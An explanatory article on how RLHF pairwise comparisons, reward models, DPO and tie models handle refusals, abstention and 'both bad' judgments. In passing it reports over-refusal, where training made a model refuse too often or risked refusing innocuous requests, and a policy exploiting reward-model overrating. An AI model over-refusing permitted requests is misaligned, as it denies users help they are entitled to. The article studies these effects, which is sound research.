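# Whether pairwise comparison can express refusals, uncertainty and abstention

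## What does a pairwise comparison record, and how does it become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people want. It usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater, either a person or an AI model, judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments, fit a numerical score to them, and train the model to give answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method works on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and then to ChatGPT. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains, RLHF is now one of several training stages, which also include imitating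 example answers and practising on tasks with checkable results.

A good assistant has to decline some requests and admit when it does not know something. A rater who reads two bad answers may want to reject both. Whether pairwise comparisons can express these judgments depends on what each comparison records and how developers use it.

A model might be asked, "In what year did Aldermere get its first railway station?" Aldermere is an invented village, and in this example the model's training text contained nothing reliable about the station. Answer A is "Aldermere's first station opened in 1871." Answer B is "I don't know when Aldermere's first station opened." A rater sees the two side by side and clicks "B is better". The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer (B) and the rejected answer (A).

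The record doesn't show why the rater preferred B, how certain the rater was, or whether a third answer with the right year would have beaten both. The rater may have admired B's honesty, or may have looked up the date, found A wrong, and considered B only less bad. The record is the same in either case. A choice of A is no more informative, since a rater who picks A because the year is correct leaves the same data as one who picks it because it sounds well informed. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense, only better than the alternative shown.

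In practice, rating forms usually collect more than a choice between two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Raters chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked "Neither response is valid", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT's raters ranked the answers, gave each a quality score from 1 to 7, and filled in a set of yes-or-no flags, including one for hallucination (invented facts). But most of this information is never used in training. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the data to chosen and rejected responses and keeps the ratings separately.

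### From the click to the trained model

The InstructGPT procedure is still the standard way to explain the steps. Ouyang and colleagues first had people write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which gave a starting model. They then collected candidate answers, mostly from models trained this way, and had a rater rank between four and nine of them for each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so about 40 contractors produced many comparisons from about 33,000 prompts.

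The next step turns the pairs into a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number where it used to output a prediction of the next word. The link between the scores and the raters' clicks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

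P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

If the abstaining answer B has a score of 2 and the guess A has a score of 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 raters should choose B. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the chance that one beats the other.

Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded clicks likely. The loss for one comparison is

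loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, a click on B gives a loss of 0.31 and a click on A gives a loss of 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If 73 of 100 raters choose B, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1; if 99 choose B, the best difference is about 4.6. So the difference between the two scores, called the preference strength, reflects how lopsidedly raters choose, not how much better any one of them thought B was. In practice, few pairs get 100 raters, so the reward model has to pool evidence across similar pairs. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the clicks just as well, and no score marks the point where answers become acceptable.

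The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with higher scores. Raters take no part in this stage. Because a policy that chases the score too hard ends up with text the reward model happens to overrate, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

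training reward = r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)].

Here π is the probability under the current policy, π₀ the probability under the starting model, and β sets how much drift costs.

The penalty affects how often the trained model abstains. The best policy under this objective is found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model says "I don't know" to the Aldermere question 10% of the time and otherwise answers "1871", and the scores are still 2 and 1. The abstention rate rises to about 23% with β = 1 and to 45% with β = 0.5. In both cases the trained model still guesses more often than not, even though most raters prefer the abstention and the reward model scores it higher. The result depends on the strength of the preference, on β, and on how often the starting model abstained,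 as well as on the order of the scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the policy's own probabilities could replace the reward scores. They substituted β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] for r(answer) in the Bradley–Terry loss and trained the language model directly on the pairs. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the push is strongest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two. Lambert notes that both probabilities can fall during DPO, with the rejected answer's falling further, and that the lost probability may go to answers no rater has looked at. An "I don't know" answer can therefore become less likely even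 when raters preferred it.

### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues asked raters for comparisons rather than scores mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Their raters watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair. Predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the true reward varied a lot, but neither approach was reliably better on the Atari games. For language, Lambert adds that judging is far easier than writing, so a rater who could never write a good poem can still say which of two is better.

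Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed about 73% of the time. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) measured 63% agreement on a form that also allowed "equal", with half credit when only one of the two raters chose it. The study also collected separate scores for the same answers, and among human raters the scores and the comparisons gave different verdicts in 58% of cases. That figure overstates the conflict because it includes pairs with equal scores where the comparison still named a winner. Still, the case for comparisons is only that they work better than the alternatives. The original evidence also came from robots and video games, where nothing on the screen corresponds to "I don't know".

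### Refusal, abstention, hedge and both-bad verdict

Several different things go by the name of "not answering", and they fail in different ways.

In a refusal, the model declines a request because it should not fulfil it. For example, someone asks how to read a neighbour's email, and the model replies, "I won't help with getting into another person's account." If the user had only forgotten the password to their own account, the same reply would be an over-refusal, which is a refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

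In an abstention, such as Answer B about Aldermere, the model declines to assert something because it does not know it. Nothing is wrong with the request, and a model that knew the date should give it.

A hedge keeps the claim but states it with less confidence, as in "It was probably 1871, but I'm not sure." Unlike an abstention, a hedged claim can turn out true or false. Its stated confidence can also be well or badly calibrated, depending on how closely it matches how often such claims are true.

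The rater, not the model, gives the both-bad verdict. If the two answers are "1871" and "1874", both invented, a rater might want to record that neither is acceptable. A tie doesn't record this, because it means only that neither answer is better, and two excellent answers can also tie. Without a both-bad verdict, one of the bad answers has to win. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their raters include a case of this kind, a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other wrongly names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should rank the Spain answer higher because the user asked about the winner. This is sensible advice for ranking, but it means that an answer with two false statements can enter the data as "chosen".

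The answer's uncertainty is also easy to confuse with the rater's. An answer expresses uncertainty in its text, for example by saying "I'm not sure", while the rater's doubt is recorded, if at all, in the verdict. A rater can be certain that the unsure answer is better, or can hesitate between two confident answers. Christiano and colleagues let raters say that they were unable to compare two clips. When fitting the reward model, they also assumed that raters respond at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted preference from exceeding 95%. Bansal and colleagues used an AI model as a second kind of rater, showed it each pair in both orders, and recorded "equal" when its verdict changed with the order. In the NVIDIA data, a zero can result from some raters slightly preferring one answer and others slightly preferring the other, even if no rater called them equal.

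A preference probability of 0.73 predicts which response raters will choose, and none of these numbers measures whether "1871" is true. A reward model could predict raters' choices perfectly and still contain no information about how often the policy's dates are correct.

### Where a preference can get lost

Even if a developer wants the model to abstain on the Aldermere question, and thoughtful raters would agree, that preference can be lost at four points before it reaches the trained model: the candidates offered, the options on the form, the rater's choice, and the fitting.

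Raters can only choose among the candidates in front of them. If a model abstains in 2% of its answers to a prompt, about 4% of random pairs will contain one abstention and one guess. Nearly all the others will contain two guesses, so a guess will win. The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe requests, and their guidelines told raters to flag tasks that needed information from after July 2024 or abilities such as internet access. These choices have good practical reasons in a dataset about general helpfulness, but they affect the prompts on which a refusal or an abstention would often have been the best answer. Fixing this requires adding the missing prompts and answers, since changing the form would not help.

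The form limits what a rater can express about the candidates. Lambert describes the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude, which runs from "A much better" to "B much better" and has no midpoint. A rater who thinks both answers are unacceptable still has to rate one as better. An extra option would help here if a later step in the process used it.

The rater then has to choose the abstention, and that choice depends heavily on the instructions. Raters labelling training data for InstructGPT put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order for the final evaluations. They left training the model to refuse for later work, partly because models might over-generalize and refuse innocuous requests. By contrast, the NVIDIA guidelines say that when a question has no definite answer, raters should generally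 prefer the response that addresses this. Raters also should not penalize an answer that declines for lack of recent knowledge if it explains itself properly. The Aldermere question has a definite answer that the model doesn't know, so these rules do not quite settle it. The same pair of answers could plausibly get opposite labels under the two sets of instructions, with no change to the form. The remedy for that is better instructions or better-informed raters.

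What remains is the fitting, where developers decide which of the recorded verdicts the loss will use.

| Work | Verdicts the rater could give | What the fitting used |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | One clip better; equally good; unable to compare | Preferences, and "equally good" as a half-and-half target |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking with ties encouraged; a 1–7 mark; flags | Pairs with a winner |
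| Bansal and colleagues | One answer better; equal | Pairs with a winner (for the model trained on comparisons) |
| Wang and colleagues | Six grades of preference; neither valid | Pairs with a winner on average, and no "neither" vote |

Only the oldest of these procedures kept its ties. In the newest, raters could mark both responses as bad, and if even one of the three to five raters did so, the whole sample was removed from the dataset. A developer that already collects these votes doesn't need to give raters a new option, only to train with a loss that can use the votes. It is hard to say how common discarding such votes is among the largest developers. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and closed developers publish less.

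## Can a comparison say that neither answer is acceptable?

When a rater has to choose between "1871" and "1874", both invented, the record still shows one as the winner. More raters would not help, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, and that difference stays the same if both scores are lowered equally.

Take any prompt and add the same number c to the score of every answer to it. The probability that a rater prefers B to A becomes

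e^(r(B)+c) / (e^(r(A)+c) + e^(r(B)+c)) = e^c · e^r(B) / [e^c · (e^r(A) + e^r(B))] = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The factor e^c cancels, so the probability doesn't change. The training loss depends on the scores only through these probabilities, so the shifted scores fit every recorded click exactly as well as the originals. A developer with a million raters per pair could learn precisely how far apart two answers are and still not know whether both are good or both are terrible. The constant c can also differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences, for rankings of many answers as well as for pairs. So asking raters to rank nine answers at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, doesn't reveal whether the answers are good or terrible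 either.

A trained reward model gives each answer a score, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the answer is good, because the raters' choices don't set the overall level of the scores. That level comes from the network's starting weights and from whatever the network carries over from one prompt to another. A developer can require the average score to be zero, which *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) mentions as a way to reduce variance. Zero is then the score of an average answer in the data, and that answer is bad if the model that wrote the data invents most of its dates.

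Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, and another gives the same answers −3 and −4. The second model's scores are both 5 lower, so both models predict that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Now suppose raters can also reject both answers, and this third choice has a score of 0. If raters choose among the three in proportion to e^score, the share who reject both is 1 / (1 + e² + e¹), or 9%, with the first model's scores and 1 / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or 94%, with the second's.

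| Scores | Prefer the better answer, if forced to choose | Pick the better answer | Pick the worse answer | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −3 and −4 | 73% | 5% | 2% | 94% |

In both rows, 73% of the raters who pick an answer pick the better one. The forced comparison records only that percentage from the table.

### Giving rejection a score

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) proposes the three-way calculation as a model for collecting preference data. Rho and Lee took it from the economics of consumer choice, where an "outside option" represents the customer who considers the products and buys none.

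The derivation starts from the idea that each option i has some value to the rater, s_i + ε_i. The first part is fixed, and the second is random and varies from one judgment to the next. Option 0 is rejecting everything. The rater picks whichever option has the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), then the probability of picking option i works out as

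P(i) = e^s_i / (e^s_0 + e^s_1 + … + e^s_J).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with more terms, and adding a constant to every s still changes nothing. Rho and Lee use that freedom to put rejection at zero. They define R_i = s_i − s_0 and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s_0, which gives

P(i) = e^R_i / (1 + e^R_1 + … + e^R_J) and P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^R_1 + … + e^R_J).

Dividing the first by the second removes the shared denominator:

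R_i = log [P(i) / P(reject all)].

The score of an answer is now the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. In the first row of the table, 67% divided by 9% is about 7.4, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. Because a developer can count rejections, the data fully determine this score. It is positive when raters pick the answer more often than they reject the whole set, and negative when they pick it less often. The standard for rejection can also vary with the prompt. A rater may reject a date that is one year off but accept a poem with one clumsy line, and with R, developers can account for both standards without writing them down.

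Training changes very little, since the loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. If a rater rejects two answers with scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 2.41 and the update lowers both scores. If the scores are already −3 and −4, the loss is only 0.07. A forced choice, by contrast, always raises one score and lowers the other.

Rho and Lee warn developers against rebalancing the data when rejections are very common or very rare, because the share of rejections is the evidence for where zero lies. By their formula, keeping only half of the rejected pairs raises every score by log 2, or about 0.69, so an answer that scored −0.5 would count as acceptable. A developer who drops all of the rejected pairs can no longer determine where zero lies.

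The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the random parts are independent. Under the formula, raters reject both of two answers that score −3 about 91% of the time. With twenty answers that score −3, the figure for rejecting them all falls to 50%, even if all twenty are rewordings of "It opened in 1871". A sensible rater would not become more likely to accept a wrong date because it appears twenty times. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for a fixed prompt, and say that tasks with closely related alternatives would need a richer model. The distortion is small on a form with only two answers.

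### An experiment with film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the idea on best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n answers to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. They first trained the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, a very small language model, to write positive film reviews. They then had it write two continuations for each of 12,000 openings from negative reviews.

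A sentiment classifier, rather than people, rated these continuations by estimating the probability that each was positive. Rho and Lee rescaled that probability to run from −1 to 1 and treated the result as the continuation's true quality, with anything below zero unacceptable. To simulate a rater's choice, they added Gumbel noise to the two continuations' scores and to a score of zero for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices and tested it on 1,000 unseen prompts.

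With one sample per prompt, the reward model gave a positive score to 104 unacceptable continuations. With the best of 32 samples, the number rose to 210, even though the average true quality of the chosen continuations also went up. Rho and Lee attribute the rise to hard prompts, on which nearly every continuation is bad. Each extra sample makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate at least one bad continuation, and choosing the highest score then selects an overrated one.

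Their remedy is a threshold that rises with the number of samples. They collected prompts on which the generator almost never produced anything acceptable, and measured F, the distribution of the scores that the reward model gave there. The threshold τ for n samples solves

F(τ)^n = F(0),

so that the best of n bad samples is as likely to stay below τ as a single bad sample is to stay below zero. This gave thresholds of 0.599 for 16 samples and 0.748 for 32. The system drew 16 continuations, stopped if the best one cleared the threshold, and otherwise drew 16 more. The number of unacceptable continuations that passed fell from 210 to 63, a 70% cut, while the average true quality slipped from 0.486 to 0.466.

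That result needs some care. The share of acceptable continuations that got through fell from 95.4% to 65.7%, so the stricter rule turned away about a third of the good ones. And the 210 came from the same reward model, the one trained with the outside option. The drop to 63 therefore measures the effect of raising the threshold. The experiment never compares the new reward model with an ordinary one trained on forced choices. When Rho and Lee left the threshold at zero and only let the system stop early, 225 unacceptable continuations passed. Knowing where zero lies gives a threshold a meaning, but it doesn't make the estimated scores accurate. (The outcome counts also add up to 2,000 for each method, against a stated 1,000 prompts, so the contrast between methods is safer to use than any rate per prompt.)

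Rho and Lee programmed the simulated raters to follow the Gumbel formula, so the experiment cannot show whether people reject answers in this pattern. The simulated raters are also very noisy. They would reject a pair of continuations with the worst possible quality, −1 each, only 58% of the time. "Unacceptable" here means gloomy in tone, which is very different from containing a false date or a dangerous instruction.

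### Rejections that developers already collect

People have rejected both answers in many recorded comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, has a both-bad button, and Wang and colleagues included the option "Neither response is valid" on the form for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. Under their guidelines, raters should use this option only when both answers rate 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness and are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. If both answers could be better but neither contains a critical error, raters should choose between them.

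One such vote was enough to remove a sample, a rule that Wang and colleagues kept from their earlier HelpSteer2-Preference. Rho and Lee single out that dataset as a case where developers had an outside option and used it only to clean the data. The rule is reasonable if the aim is a reliable ranking, since raters are likely to disagree about which of two useless answers is better. But it removes a pair of invented answers only if a rater notices that both are wrong. Suppose three raters see "1871" and "1874", both wrong dates for a station. The pair is removed if one of them looks the station up and votes "neither", but if nobody checks, it stays and an invented date goes into training as the chosen answer.

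The discarded pairs also contained usable rankings. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) had language models generate preferences between two wrong answers, then trained other language models on them. The preferences were only moderately reliable, at best 20.9% better than guessing. Across seven models and eight datasets, training on them still produced answers that were less wrong and sometimes correct, and it improved calibration overall. So a developer can learn from a both-bad pair which answer is less bad, as well as that both fail. A forced choice records only which answer is less bad, and a rater who rejects every answer on Rho and Lee's form never says which one that is.

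A form can ask for both. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and then rank the answers for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. A rater could mark two answers unsafe and still say which was worse. From the harmlessness judgments Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model", which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Its loss contains the usual Bradley–Terry term for the ranking, plus a term for each label:

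−log σ(s · C(answer)), with s = +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one.

Here C is the cost and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Dai and colleagues interpret the extra term as a comparison with an imaginary answer that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. This is the same idea as the outside option, but it came two years earlier and used human labels. The cost model put test answers on the correct side of zero 95.6% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% of the time in the two later rounds. At least for safety, this is better evidence than the film reviews provided that people's verdicts can set a usable zero.

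*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to the ranking term because it forces the cost model to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. The paper recommends training on the safe and unsafe labels alone. The objection seems overstated, since the label terms pull both costs below zero whatever their order. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a plain safety classifier as the cost signal, and it reduced harm much less than combining the ranking and label terms did.

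### Why training can often do without the zero

Plain comparisons can be defended against much of this, because the missing constant doesn't affect the policy that training aims for. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding c to every score multiplies every answer's share by the same e^(c/β), which the rescaling removes. With β = 1, the model that started out abstaining 10% of the time ends up abstaining 23% of the time, whether the abstention and the guess score 2 and 1 or −3 and −4. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, and their method, DPO, trains on the comparisons without needing the constant.

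Shifting every reward by the same amount can still affect training under proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the default algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage. PPO compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the typical reward for that prompt. If all the rewards drop by 5 and the estimate starts where it was, the early updates treat every answer as worse than typical. Wu and colleagues proved that PPO can therefore make different updates from two reward models that contain the same preference information, whereas DPO cannot, and they regard this as a source of instability. The shift changes the course of training but not its target, and a method that scores several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average avoids the problem.

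The defender can go further. A comparison does express "it would be better to decline" as long as one of the two candidates declines. Write D for an answer such as "I don't know when Aldermere's first station opened." The Bradley–Terry model then gives

r(answer) − r(D) = log [P(answer preferred to D) / P(D preferred to answer)],

which is Rho and Lee's formula with a real answer in place of the outside option. One declining answer can also anchor several others. If raters prefer D to "1871" by a gap of 1, and "1871" to "1874" by a gap of 1, the model predicts that 88% would prefer D to "1874", though no rater ever saw that pair.

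In training, a written answer has an advantage over a rejection button because the policy can produce it. A thousand rejections of "1871" and "1874" lower both scores, but the policy will go on inventing dates unless another answer outscores them. If those were the only two answers it could give, the equal drop in their scores would cancel out.

A declining answer is not interchangeable with a rejection by the rater. Suppose the Aldermere date is on the first page of every local history, and the rater knows it. The rater may want to reject both "1871" and "I don't know", but a comparison between them would still produce a winner. The score of a declining answer is also a less steady reference point than a rejection, because it depends on qualities such as the answer's tone and whether it suggests where else to look.

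Developers already deliberately include refusals among the answers being compared. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes safety pairs in which a refusal was the chosen answer and the model's own reply was the rejected one. Refusals written by people had low probability under the model, and training it to prefer them made it refuse too often and damaged its other abilities. The developers avoided both problems by instructing the model to refuse and using the refusals it wrote.

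*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to abstention. The researchers paired each of 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, with sets of ten passages. Half of the sets contained the passage that answers the question. From the other half, the researchers removed that passage and everything else on the same topic. Four language models answered every question from every set, an AI judge labelled the answers, and a fixed rule turned the labels into comparisons. When the needed passage was missing, the rule ranked an abstention above any attempt to answer.

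Before any such training, most of the models that Franzone and colleagues tested were only slightly better than chance at picking the better answer on an existing benchmark. DPO on that benchmark's training pairs improved one of them, Ministral-8B, on completeness, on faithfulness to the passages and most of all on recognizing when to abstain. This is direct evidence that ordinary comparisons can carry the judgment "better to abstain", although it concerns how well a model judges answers and doesn't show how often the model would abstain when giving its own. If two models both attempted an unanswerable question, both were wrong to answer, but the rule counted this as a tie and the researchers discarded the pair. They kept 1,220 of 3,600 possible comparisons.

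Including the right candidate doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests, one using about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers. The report attributes the failures to DPO's training metrics, which cover two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on how it begins an answer when writing freely. A model that strongly tends to comply before training can learn to rank the pairs correctly and still comply. The failure was in the fitting, since the data contained the preference.

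### Which uses suffer

The damage depends on what a developer does with the scores. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models used for selection, sorts common operations by whether a shift in all the scores for one prompt would affect them. The shift doesn't affect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt or between two policies on the same set of prompts. But it changes which answers are kept when a developer takes the top-scoring fraction across many prompts or accepts everything above one global threshold.

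A developer filtering a training set, for example, might generate answers to 100,000 prompts and keep the highest-scoring tenth to train the next model. If the reward model scores history answers too high and cooking answers too low, the filter will keep answers with invented dates and discard sound recipes, and nothing in the comparison data would contradict those scores.

Best-of-n sampling picks the same answer whatever constant is added to all the scores. But if all 32 sampled dates are invented, the winner is invented too, and the system can't use its score to decide whether to withhold it, because that constant could put the score at any level. A customer-service assistant that should pass a question to a person when it has no good answer needs a threshold, and forced choices between attempted answers can't provide one.

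Training goes wrong under a narrower condition, when no rater ever compared a declining answer with an attempted one. The cancelling constant is harmless only if it applies to every answer the policy might give. Suppose the raters of the Aldermere question saw only pairs of dates. A developer could then add any number to the score of "I don't know" without changing how well the reward model fits the data, but the trained policy would be very different. If the starting model abstains 10% of the time, every date has the same score, and β is 1, the trained model abstains about 4% of the time when "I don't know" scores 1 below the dates and 69% of the time when it scores 3 above them.

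In practice, the reward model would fill the gap with what it had learned from other prompts. That may work tolerably well if raters compared abstentions with guesses on those prompts, but it may not if developers set aside the prompts that call for declining. Wang and colleagues had raters skip even requests for medical, legal and financial advice. Rejection votes could help here too. If raters reject a pair of dates in one sample and choose "I don't know" over rejection in another, the dates and the "I don't know" get scores on the same scale, so the reward model can rank them even though no rater compared them directly.

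## What does a "tie" option add?

Two answers to the Aldermere question might be "I don't know when the station opened" and "I have no reliable date for that." A rater who has to pick one can only go by the wording, and the record then shows a preference even though the difference doesn't matter. A tie option lets the rater record that neither answer is better.

People often choose the tie option. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 35% of the votes between unrelated models, 43% between different sizes of one model generation, and 44% between versions of the same model. Related models produce similarly worded answers, and visitors called more ties between models whose wording was similar. Training pairs are often two samples from a single model,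 which are even more alike, so ties are probably at least as common there.

Many developers discard close verdicts. The Llama 3 team asked raters to grade each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the team then trained only on preferences graded at the top two levels.

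### Two formulas with room for a tie

The Bradley–Terry model divides all the probability between "A is better" and "B is better", so it leaves no room for a tie even between identical answers. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a parameter θ, which is at least 1 and makes winning harder:

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + θ · e^r(A))

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ · e^r(B))

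P(tie) = 1 − P(B preferred to A) − P(A preferred to B).

With θ = 1 the ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Rao and Kupper imagined a judge who perceives the true difference between two scores with some random error. The judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, log θ, and otherwise declares a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets θ to 3 so that two equally good answers tie half the time. With θ = 3, if the abstention B scores 2 and the guess A scores 1, B wins 47.5% of comparisons, A wins 10.9%, and 41.5% are ties.

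Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970. Under Bradley–Terry, a score difference of 1 means that B beats A by odds of 2.72 to 1. Among Rao and Kupper's judges who name a winner, the odds are 47.5 to 10.9, or 4.35 to 1. Davidson wanted the odds to stay at 2.72 however many ties there were. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives

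P(B preferred) : P(A preferred) : P(tie) = e^r(B) : e^r(A) : 2ν · √(e^r(A) · e^r(B)).

The parameter ν plays the same role as θ, and ν = 1 again makes answers with equal scores tie half the time. For scores of 2 and 1, B wins 38.7% of the time, A wins 14.3%, and 47.0% of comparisons are ties. The two formulas seem to behave similarly in practice, but they imply different ways of handling ties when the loss can't accept them as input.

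### What a forced choice does to the scores

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if raters follow the Rao–Kupper formula but the form has no tie button. They assumed that a rater who sees a tie picks a winner at random. B then receives its own wins plus half the ties. With enough data, Bradley–Terry training settles on the preference strength that reproduces this share. Write d for the true strength, r(B) − r(A), and d̂ for the fitted one:

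d̂ = log [(P(B preferred) + ½ P(tie)) / (P(A preferred) + ½ P(tie))].

Putting the Rao–Kupper probabilities over a common denominator and simplifying gives

d̂ = d + log [(2θ + (1 + θ²) · e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · e^−d)].

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted strength is too small. With θ = 3 and d = 1, the term is log [(6 + 3.68) / (10 + 2.21)], or −0.23, and the fitted strength is 0.77. The shares give the same result, since B's 47.5% of wins plus half of the 41.5% of ties is 68.3%, which has log-odds of 0.77.

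The error can't exceed log [(1 + θ²) / 2θ], which is 0.51 for θ = 3. Strong preferences therefore shrink only slightly in proportion (a true strength of 4 becomes 3.51), while very weak ones shrink by about a quarter. The order of two answers never changes, so a system that only picks the highest-scoring answer is unaffected. But a trained policy changes. The model that starts out abstaining 10% of the time on the Aldermere question would end up abstaining 19% with β = 1, instead of 23%.

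If raters can choose a tie but the training loss requires a winner, the developer can also delete the ties. For a true strength of 1, the next table compares the strength that Bradley–Terry training would find after deleting ties with the strength it would find after picking a winner at random for each tie.

| Treatment of ties | Raters follow Rao–Kupper (θ = 3) | Raters follow Davidson (ν = 1) |
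|---|---|---|
| Split at random | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Deleted | 1.47 | 1.00 |

Deleting ties is harmless if Davidson's formula is right, since he designed it so that ties don't change the odds among the remaining votes. If Rao and Kupper's is right, deletion exaggerates the preference by almost half, and the abstention rate in the example rises to 33%. So a developer can't tell whether deleting ties distorts the scores without knowing something about how raters arrive at ties.

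Liu, Ge and Zhu's result also depends heavily on the assumption that raters without a tie button settle close calls by flipping a coin. In Rao and Kupper's model, a rater whose impression falls below the threshold still has an impression. If raters with no tie button follow that impression, B wins whenever the perceived difference is positive. This happens with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so the fitted strength is 1, with no bias. Real raters probably follow their impression in some close calls and choose at random in others. Some may also settle close calls by length or tone, which would tilt the scores towards those features as well as shrink them.

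The paper's experiments provide only modest evidence of the bias. In a simulation with known scores, fitting the ties properly reduced the average error in preference strength by 0.02 to 0.04. Liu, Ge and Zhu also used their formula to correct DPO on Anthropic's existing data, which has no ties. With two language models as judges, the corrected version of a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

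They had no suitable human labels for training on ties, so they asked the same two models whether the answers in each pair were "equally good". In a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, or roughly 0.5% and 2%. Visitors to Arena call ties at least fifteen times as often as either model did. The answers and instructions were different there, but the model labels are still a doubtful substitute for human ties. The advantage of fitting ties grew with their share of the training data and was clearest when the data contained only ties. Ordinary DPO is easy to beat in that last case because it has only near-arbitrary winners to learn from.

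### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues put both tie formulas into DPO in place of the Bradley–Terry model. The new loss still widens the gap between the two answers when one wins, but pushes the gap towards zero when they tie.

To test this on Chinese-to-English translation, they used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. They did the same for French-to-English on a smaller dataset. For summarization, they first trained a model with DPO, then used that model's scores to find the pair with the closest scores for each prompt.

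Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better answer as the winner, lowered performance on all three tasks. This supports the usual practice of deleting ties when the loss function cannot represent them. With either tie formula, adding the same pairs produced models that performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone. The main benefit was that these models stayed closer to the starting model.

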